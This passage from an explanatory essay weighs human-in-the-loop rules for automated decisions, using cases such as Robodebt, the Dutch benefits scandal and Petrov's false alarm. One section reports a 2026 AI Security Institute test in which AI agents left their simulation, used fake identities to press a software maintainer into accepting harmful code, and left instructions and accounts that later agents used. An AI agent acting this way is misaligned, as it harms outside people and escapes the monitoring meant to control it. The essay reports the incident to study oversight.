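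This removes the simplest way around the law, but a lot depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. A rejected applicant can demand a human review under the Act only if the regulator considers the manager's involvement a formality. That makes sense if a competent person has already considered the application. But the applicant usually can't see whether this happened, and the employer knows that a finding of meaningful involvement will spare it several duties.

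Under European and British guidance, regulators should treat a system's decisions as solely automated if reviewers almost never disagree with it. This test is easy to apply, but a system's owner can pass it in a way that adds errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. To pass the test, its owner has reviewers change 50 of the 1,000 decisions. Even if those 50 include all 20 mistakes, the other 30 changes turn correct decisions into wrong ones, so errors rise from 20 to 30.

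EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, uses a more demanding definition, under which oversight is meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. By that standard, a conscientious reviewer who makes a good system worse doesn't provide meaningful oversight, and neither do most of the bail judges who overruled the algorithm. The definition addresses Green's complaint better than a test of effort does, but an organisation would have to measure its reviewers' errors to know whether it complied. The definition isn't binding, because the supervisor adopted it only for that paper.

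The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee calls for stronger rules on automated decisions and warns that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer who is well informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to disagree and enough time to act on it.

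A regulator could check some of this by asking how many minutes each reviewer has per case, what they see apart from the output, and whether anyone has ever suffered for disagreeing. The answers would reveal the reviews that are most obviously a formality, but not whether an independent reviewer with plenty of time does the job well.

### Blame moves down to the reviewer

Legitimation can also protect the people who chose the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

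One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room.

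The Tempe crash fits the pattern less well. Prosecutors charged the safety operator and not Uber, but she probably could have prevented the crash. Someone can deserve part of the blame and still take blame that belongs to others.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "sloppy" investigative work rather than facial recognition. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

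The chief had a point, because a match that is usually wrong can still be a useful lead if detectives find other evidence before they arrest anyone. But by his own figure, 96 of every 100 matches would be wrong, and he and the vendors chose to rely on officers to catch them. An officer who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept every right one would approve about ten wrong matches and four right ones, so about 70% of the approved matches would still be wrong. A second, equally good officer would reduce this to about 20%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both are looking at the same pictures.

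Experiments suggest that the public shares some of the tendency to blame the person. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. A company that keeps a driver or reviewer may therefore face less blame for its software's mistakes, although people might judge a clerk reviewing a file differently from a driver with seconds to react.

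Following an AI's advice can also protect a reviewer from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation gave the doctor no similar protection. Approving a conventional recommendation is therefore often safer for a reviewer who fears blame, which encourages rubber-stamping.

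Lawmakers often add a person to close what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems answerable for what a machine did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes meaningful human control as an idea meant to bridge such gaps. A moral crumple zone closes the gap by blaming the wrong person. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large AI developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent problems.

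Green thinks that human oversight would reduce the accountability of agency leaders and vendors even if reviewers did their job well. But a law could hold the reviewer responsible for carelessness and the agency responsible for choosing a bad system. His examples show officials shifting blame in public, which is different from a court excusing them.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the language. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with companies' exaggerated environmental claims, for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look good while leaving out its weaknesses. The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, they argue, because information flows from its sensors to a person and instructions flow back. A system that refuses loans has no such circuit. The phrase also has a weaker everyday sense, in which someone is "in the loop" because colleagues keep them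 informed, so a company can promise that a person controls a system when that person is only kept informed about it.

A manager who receives a weekly list of dismissed drivers is in the loop in the everyday sense, but can't stop a dismissal that has already happened. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. If the person has no evident effect, describing them as "in the loop" is probably humanwashing.

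This is a useful test for an advertisement or a bill, but the paper offers little new evidence that humanwashing is common. It relies on Green and on the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, and proposes future surveys and workplace studies. The term also shouldn't cover everyone who rarely intervenes, because a person who can stop a train may be worth having even if they do so only once in ten years.

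### Would the system otherwise be banned?

Even a useless reviewer legitimizes a bad system only if someone would otherwise have stopped or repaired the system. If the system would have run with no check, a weak reviewer may still be an improvement.

Suppose an unchecked system makes 100 wrong decisions a month and people working by hand would make 40. Without a human-in-the-loop rule, there is some chance that lawmakers would withdraw the system and return the work to people. Otherwise it runs unchecked. The rule does harm when that chance is higher than

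(errors unchecked − errors with review) / (errors unchecked − errors by hand)

| Quality of review | Errors with review | The rule does harm if the chance of withdrawal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves everything | 100 | 0% |
| Weak | 80 | 33% |
| Good | 50 | 83% |

A reviewer who approves everything makes things worse if the system might otherwise have been withdrawn. A good reviewer is worth having unless the system would very likely have been withdrawn. If people working by hand would make more than 100 errors, withdrawing the system would be a mistake, and a rule that made the system acceptable would do some good.

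Michigan's fraud software is a rough example. The audit found error rates of 93% without a human and 44% with one. If review caused that difference, and withdrawing the software would have ended false accusations completely, then requiring review was the better choice unless the chance of withdrawal without it was above about 53%.

Nobody appears to have systematically studied what happens to doubtful systems when lawmakers don't require review, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Two of them support defenders of review. Michigan didn't promise to review every accusation until claimants sued. When Britain relaxed its restrictions in 2026, it let firms automate more decisions and didn't ban the systems that had previously needed human involvement.

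Other cases support Green. Texas banned using algorithms to deny health benefits, while Washington allowed it with a physician's review. Several American jurisdictions have banned police facial recognition, which Washington permits if a person meaningfully reviews high-impact decisions. Bans were therefore politically possible for both technologies, but this doesn't prove Washington would have banned either if review had not been an option.

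*Loomis* supports both sides. Loomis wanted courts to stop using COMPAS in sentencing, and the court could have agreed, so the judges' discretion helped keep the tool in use. But a Wisconsin appeals court had approved its use in sentencing the year before, without considering due process, and the *Loomis* ruling added limits and written warnings.

These cases suggest that the danger of legitimising unsafe systems is greater when a public agency needs approval for a new tool and faces organised opposition, because a promise of review may win the vote. The danger is smaller when private firms already use a system lawfully and nobody is close to banning it. Hiring software and credit scoring in most countries are closer to the second situation.

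Once a legislature has required review, it may not return to the subject for years, so a system it might later have banned stays in use. But reviewers' overrides can also leave a record of the system's mistakes, which opponents could use to have it repaired or withdrawn. That works only if somebody collects and publishes the overrides, which few human-in-the-loop rules require.

Lawmakers can also combine human review with bans and other controls. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends banning some uses of AI, requiring advance approval for other high-risk systems, and tightening the rules on human involvement. Green would likewise make agencies publicly justify a tool before adopting it. Under either proposal, someone would have to decide in advance whether a system is acceptable, rather than assume that human review makes it so. The British government's response to the committee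 was due by 14 November 2026, and Open Rights Group complains in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government missed the date.

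## Accountability: a person who must answer and a decision that can be challenged

Some defenders of human-in-the-loop rules would want a human reviewer even if the reviewer made more mistakes than the machine. Suppose a benefits office replaces caseworkers who wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims with software that wrongly refuses 3%. A woman in that 3% gains nothing from the improvement. She wants to know why the office refused her, to tell someone that its record of her income is out of date, and to get her money if she is right. If managers knew that the records were unreliable, she may also want them to face consequences.

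Experiments on accuracy can't refute this argument. But the law may be able to give her what she wants without involving a person in every decision.

### Who answers, and to whom

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the woman takes the benefits office to a tribunal, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. An actor can be an organisation or one official, and a forum can be a parliament, an auditor or a journalist.

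Consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, and the forum needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman usually can't enforce a finding, but parliament can act on it. Bovens argues that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

By this definition, an office that automates every refusal is accountable if it has to defend its refusals before a tribunal that can overturn them, while an employee who signs 200 refusals a day isn't if nobody ever asks why. Publishing the software's code doesn't meet the definition, since no particular forum has to examine it. The software can't usefully be the actor either. It may produce an explanation, but it loses nothing if a tribunal rejects it, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the software.

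Contestability means that people can challenge a decision. To challenge a refusal, a claimant must know about it and the reasons for it, be able to send evidence, and reach someone who can change it. Crick points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision, and that a general account of how a system works may not explain what happened in their case.

American credit card law gives people a strong way to challenge a bill without saying whether an employee or a program must review it. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The company's deadline protects the customer, and so does keeping the money until the company has answered.

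Making someone answer for a system doesn't guarantee that people can challenge its decisions, or the reverse. A minister can resign over a faulty system without any claimant getting a refund, and a claimant can win an appeal without anyone explaining why the software was wrong.

### Approval, appeal and a named official

A "human decision" can mean at least three arrangements. Under prior approval, a person signs off on each decision before it takes effect. Under a right of appeal, the software decides and a person reconsiders the cases that people dispute. Under the third arrangement, the law makes a named official answerable for the whole system, with the power to have it repaired or switched off.

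Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, 10,000 of them refusals, and receives 500 appeals.

| Arrangement | Staff time a year | What the person can do | What the person can't easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval, five minutes a case | 8,333 hours | Stop a mistake before it does harm | Learn anything that isn't in the file |
| Appeal, two hours a case | 1,000 hours | Hear the claimant's evidence | Help people who don't appeal |
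| Named official, full time | About 1,700 hours | Have the system repaired or withdrawn | Give each claimant a hearing |

Appeal officers can spend 24 times as long on each case and still need only about an eighth of the staff time. But they act after the harm has begun. An appeal can restore a benefit with interest, but it can't give back a year in prison. Where a mistake can't be undone, a person should be involved before the decision takes effect, preferably one who hears from the individual instead of reading a score.

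The EU uses appeals in this way for online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but qualified staff must be involved in handling any complaint about the removal. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog, question whether this later review can make up for harm the removal has already caused.

British banks must assign responsibilities to individual senior managers, whom regulators can punish personally. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for his part in the failure. He was held accountable without having approved each customer's transfer, and such approvals would not have seemed useful.

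A named official without the power to stop the system can still become a scapegoat. Making whoever uses the software responsible for oversight also has limits. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support under the EU's AI Act is too big a task for individual judges alone.

### Arguments for judgement by a person

#### Each case on its own merits

One argument for human decisions is that people deserve individual justice, meaning that someone assesses their case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can provide this. Suppose an office cuts the benefits of anyone who misses an appointment, and a man misses his because his son is in hospital. A programmer can add an exception for sick children, but the next claimant may have a reason nobody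 thought of.

Individual fairness, a similar-sounding idea from computer science, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Binns (2020) argues that it contradicts individual justice. Individual fairness depends on comparing people, so a system that cut the benefits of every parent with a child in hospital would satisfy it while ignoring each parent's reasons.

When people judge each case individually, they judge similar cases differently. The US federal sentencing guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Studies cited in Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) found that differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes this as evidence that adding human discretion did more harm than good. The studies don't show which sentences were right,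 but a defendant whose sentence depends heavily on which judge he gets has a fair complaint too.

The argument has also become harder to make since Binns wrote, because current AI systems can read the father's letter and take an unforeseen reason into account. So the case for having a person decide now depends less on whether a machine can do this and more on whether anyone owes the father a human judgement about his reason.

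Individual justice requires someone who learns about the individual. An appeal officer who reads the letter and can make an exception can provide it, unlike an employee who sees only a name, a score and a button to approve.

#### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect arguments about human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they offer one that doesn't depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, since a juror who convicts someone could later be a defendant. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

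Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if its purpose is to make judges take punishment seriously, a legislature might get the same restraint by capping the sentences an AI could impose.

That reply works only if role-reversibility has no value of its own, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would deny. A more practical problem is that many human decision-makers hardly meet the ideal. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never need a visa to enter her own country, and a well-paid manager at a benefits office may never claim a benefit. The argument is strongest for juries and weaker for most of the offices where governments have automated decisions.

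Where role-reversibility applies, it requires more than human-in-the-loop rules usually do. A juror who approved a machine's verdict after a five-minute check wouldn't be judging the defendant. Role-reversibility supports leaving some decisions, such as criminal verdicts, entirely to people, so it gives little support to rules that only require a person to approve a machine's output.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. Prisoners have no right to a pardon, yet a state can owe them someone who will consider granting one. Pardons come after the decision,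 so this too is an argument for a hearing afterward.

#### Rules that nobody voted for

The third argument concerns due process, the American constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron explains that agencies traditionally make rules through one procedure, with public comment, and apply them through another, with notice and a hearing for the individual. Automated systems merge the two. Programmers often change a policy when they turn it into code, and the system then applies the changed policy to everyone.

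Suppose the law gives a benefit to households that earn less than $2,000 in the month they apply, but a programmer has the software use the previous year's income divided by 12. A worker who lost her job last week is then denied the benefit. The public never had a chance to comment on the change, and she can't challenge it if the office tells her only that her income is too high.

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes American benefit systems that cut people off without explanation. The decisions were hard to challenge because the systems kept no audit trail of the rules and data behind each one. Court appeals were also of limited use because of automation bias.

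Prior approval does little to catch a rule that a programmer has coded wrongly, because the reviewer sees an income figure and a limit that both look correct, and signs. Citron instead proposes a model of quality control in which the government actively investigates whether its systems apply the law accurately, which would partly replace claimants' challenges. Her argument supports audit trails, specific reasons for decisions, and an official who must defend the code. It also supports appeals, provided the person who hears them may question the rule as well as the arithmetic.

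### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than Peng and colleagues, who mean a statistical property. Huq means, roughly, a system that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

He objects to the idea that people are more respectful or easier to understand than machines. A rushed official who looks through someone's failings and ranks them can be more humiliating than a machine that doesn't judge. Other people's minds are also opaque, and governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He suspects that wanting a human involved may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

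The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, offers a commercial example in support. eBay's automated tool for settling disputes seems to work so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But people who disagree with the tax office can't go elsewhere, as unhappy eBay customers can.

Huq's most important argument concerns appeals. Like Green, he expects money and knowledge to affect who appeals, whether or not the decision was wrong. Some appeals that should fail will succeed, and those successes are errors too. Suppose 500 of the office's 10,000 refusals were wrong. If 10% of those 500 people appeal, along with 5% of the people rightly refused, the office receives 525 appeals, 50 of which should succeed. An appeal officer who grants 80% of those 50 and 10% of the rest corrects 40 mistakes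 and makes about 48 new ones.

The result depends on who appeals. If 20% of the wrongly refused people appealed, the officer would correct 80 mistakes and still make 48. Even in the first version, appeals reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a wrongful payment, which is usually plausible for people who depend on benefits. But Huq's concern about fairness remains, because the 450 who don't appeal may be poorer than the 50 who do.

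He develops the point in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* with the example of exam grades. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, British authorities used an algorithm to set grades for A-levels, which decide university places. Critics said that it favoured richer schools. Individual appeals would have let confident families raise their own children's grades, while leaving the generous grades at richer schools in place. Within days, after a public outcry, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, which helped students who would never have appealed.

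Huq would enforce the right he proposes through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because complaints give a partial and distorted picture of how a system performs. An outside auditor matters because an agency may benefit from its own mistakes. Psyche reports that the Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after it began using its MIDAS software to accuse claimants of fraud.

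These are good arguments against requiring human approval of every case, but weaker ones against appeals. An audit can show that a system is wrong 3% of the time without showing that one claimant's record contains another person's income. Huq answers that an error is not in itself a wrong, and that criminal courts also accept some wrongful convictions. But people convicted in criminal courts can appeal, so the comparison supports letting claimants appeal too.

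Huq also thinks appeals add little where the law lists exactly which facts count, because a new kind of reason can't affect the result. But an appeal can still correct errors in those facts. The worker whose old salary counted against her, for example, could submit a recent payslip.

Audits and appeals can also help each other, so the best policy is probably to have both. Huq accepts that individual review may help find problems throughout a system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the case more strongly, arguing that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many people.

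### How many people appeal

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers selling plans on the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace denied 19% of claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

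Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, has higher rates of both. These insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 306,000 denials, or nearly one in ten, were therefore fully or partly overturned.

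Nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and many succeed because their doctor sends a missing document, which may not mean the first decision was careless. If unappealed denials were wrong only a quarter as often as appealed ones, about 577,000 people would have wrongly gone without approval, nearly twice as many as won their appeals. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, so they measure how well appeals work as a safeguard, not the software's accuracy.

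They also help compare prior approval with appeal. Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, and Washington State's new law has a similar requirement. A person was therefore supposed to have checked many of these denials, yet most of those that were appealed were still overturned. The second reviewer must not have taken part in the first decision, and often has new evidence from a doctor arguing for the patient.

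Huq is right that an appeal protects only those who use it, but a legislature can change how many do. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must already send the case to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. A law could go further by putting a one-click appeal on every refusal, or by continuing payments while an appeal is pending. Both would also attract more undeserving appeals, so they make most sense where a wrongful refusal does serious harm.

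### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Two government scandals help test whether a missing reviewer or an ignored challenge does more harm. The first was Australia's Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual tax records. It divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and could demand money back if the average was higher than the reported income.

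Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, unless she could find payslips to prove otherwise, sometimes from years earlier.

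The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Before the scheme, staff had usually checked such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Dropping those checks did damage, but a reviewer told to accept the average would have approved the same debts.

People did challenge the debts. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else, and no official had to explain why it was ignoring the tribunal's reasoning. It also didn't appeal, which avoided a public court ruling that would have affected the whole scheme. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, when a claimant's case reached the Federal Court.

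The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. It used a risk-scoring model that counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Parents could appeal, and an employee examined the claims that the model flagged, but Amnesty International found that the employee received no information about why the model had flagged them.

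Parents could also go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, under which parents had to repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees. Some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one.

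A rule requiring a person to approve every case would probably not have prevented either scandal, unless that person had the evidence and the authority to reject the method. The Australian tribunal understood the problem more than two years before the scheme ended, but each of its rulings bound the department only in that case. In the Dutch case, the right of appeal failed to protect people because the judges upheld the harsh interpretation of the law.

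A legislature could address the Australian failure by requiring an agency to publish how many automated decisions it reverses on appeal. A named official would also have to explain to parliament or an auditor, within a fixed time, why a rejected method is still in use. If the official had no good answer, the agency would have to suspend the method for everyone. These rules would cover every part of Bovens's definition, including the consequences.

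Lawmakers could also let people challenge a system together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for individual rights and several kinds of group right to contest AI systems. A group right would suit people like the Robodebt claimants, most of whom had the same objection. It would also partly answer Huq's concern about inequality, because one well-prepared challenge could protect people who would never have appealed on their own. But groups also need money and lawyers, so the right would do little for poor claimants unless someone funded their challenges.

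## Human review as a way to catch new failures and reverse course

Appeals and audits deal with failures that somebody already recognises, but defenders of human-in-the-loop rules also worry about failures that nobody has seen yet. They accept that a reviewer may add everyday errors, but think those errors are worth tolerating to keep people around who can notice that a system has gone wrong, stop it and do the work themselves.

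### Why a good average says little about a new failure

Suppose a vendor tests benefits software on 10,000 past cases and it never confuses two people with the same name. The true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 people in a million decisions. This limit holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones. A new law, a redesigned form or a person trying to fool the software can cause failures that no number of past cases would reveal.

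Errors also cluster when one system makes every decision. If 500 clerks make a million decisions a year and each gets 2% wrong for unrelated reasons, they make about 20,000 mistakes a year, with little variation between years. Software that made the same decisions perfectly in 49 years out of 50, but got them all wrong in the other year because of a faulty update, would also average 20,000 mistakes a year, yet a test in a normal year would find none. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in several incidents because they all ran the same software.

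Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting an error (noticing that the system's behaviour is inadequate) and handover (taking over when the system fails). An official might be able to do one without the other. For example, a claims officer could see that refusals have doubled since Monday but not know how to decide a claim by hand.

### What the new failure would have to cost

The reviewer in the earlier arithmetic raised a system's error rate from 2% to 3.74%, which adds 17,400 errors over a million decisions. Count each as one unit of harm. Suppose there is also a 10% chance, over the same million decisions, of a novel failure that reviewers would stop 30% of the time. Review then prevents, on average, 3% of whatever the failure would cost, so it pays only if

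0.1 × 0.3 × cost of the failure > 17,400

The failure would have to do more harm than 580,000 ordinary errors. If it affected 20,000 people, it would have to do each of them 29 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A failure on the scale of Robodebt, which had about 433,000 victims, would pass the threshold if each wrongful debt was about a third worse than an ordinary error. But a reviewer told to accept the averaging method would not have stopped Robodebt, so 30% is too optimistic for a failure of that kind.

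The threshold moves a great deal with the two probabilities:

| Chance of a novel failure | Share that reviewers would stop | Review pays if the failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 290,000 units |
| 10% | 30% | 580,000 units |
| 10% | 5% | 3.5 million units |
| 1% | 30% | 5.8 million units |
| 1% | 5% | 34.8 million units |

The calculation leaves out reviewers' wages. At $60 an hour, five-minute reviews of a million decisions cost $5 million. If an ordinary error does $100 of harm, wages add 50,000 units and raise the threshold from 580,000 to about 2.2 million. The calculation also leaves out delay, which falls mostly on people whose cases the system would have decided correctly. And it assumes that reviewers stop the failure before it does any damage, though they would probably notice it only after some people had suffered.

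The hardest omission to fix is the probability of a new failure, which nobody knows. A defender of human review can assume 10% and a critic 0.1%, and no record of ordinary operation will show who is right. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also means the argument could justify almost any reviewer at almost any price. An agency can at least estimate how often its reviewers would notice a failure by planting faults and counting how many they catch. But if reviewers see planted faults too often, they may stop trusting a system that works.

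### Petrov and the missile alarm

Stanislav Petrov's response to a Soviet false alarm is a well-known case of a person catching a machine's unexpected failure. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge whether the attack was real. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but that radar operators saw no missiles and the clarity of the alert made him suspicious. He reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

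Petrov put the odds at 50-50. He also thought anyone else on his team would have raised the alarm, because the others were professional soldiers and only he had a civilian education. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on shift that night.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives further reasons for Petrov's doubt. A real American attack would hardly have used so few missiles, and the satellite system was new and its reliability was still in question. A commission reportedly found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting, but Petrov could see that the alarm made no sense without knowing the cause.

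Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, considers a catastrophe to have been extremely unlikely, although popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig thinks officers there would probably have recognised it as false. If the leadership had believed it, they would at most have sent a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order later. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Petrov's judgement was correct and useful, but others in the chain of command could also have caught the error, and the slow procedure gave them time to do so.

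A less famous Soviet incident may be better evidence, because it tested many groups of people at once. Podvig writes that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

American computers failed too. According to the Arms Control Association, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was once told that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned that software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system.

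These episodes support the claim that people can spot a false alarm that a computer can't. But Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary, and no such record can include a false alarm that ended in nuclear war. He also thinks it helped that operators widely considered the warning systems unreliable. Reviewers of a system that is right 99.9% of the time have much less reason to doubt it, and automation bias would make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

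### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the simulation in 10 of 122 test runs and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

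AISI did not expect the agents to use their open internet access against real people. It had given them that access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do, so the incident doesn't show how often publicly available models would behave this way. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

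Defenders of human review can fairly cite the maintainer, who stopped something that AISI had never seen an AI agent try. But many software projects have a person check each proposed change without any law requiring it, and the maintainer was in a much better position than most legally required reviewers. The maintainer knew the project and could refuse the change with little disruption because the software works without it, whereas an official who refuses to sign a stack of automated decisions holds up the whole office.

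No one was watching the agents closely as they worked, and the behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The runs were also not fully isolated from each other, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. A second copy of a system may therefore spread a failure instead of catching it.

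### People who only watch

The argument that human review can catch new failures depends on reviewers who still know the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who only monitor a machine tend to lose that knowledge. The paper is mainly about industrial plant operators, with examples from aviation.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, overcorrects and keeps swinging above and below the target. Operators lose this skill without practice, so one who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner again. That operator takes over only when something has probably gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

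Knowledge fades in the same way. People build it by acting and seeing what happens, and a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same concern about Allegheny County's newer call screeners.

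Monitoring is hard even for someone who has kept the skill. Bainbridge cites experiments in which highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell when it is wrong, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

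If she is right, a law that requires a person to sit at a screen and approve outputs gradually weakens the ability it is supposed to preserve. In the worked example, the threshold rises from 580,000 units to about 3.5 million if reviewers would stop 5% of novel failures instead of 30%.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She did not conclude that people should leave the control room.

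### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

Hardly anyone had measured this for modern AI until Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres had begun using such software for some examinations, and the researchers looked at those the same doctors did without it.

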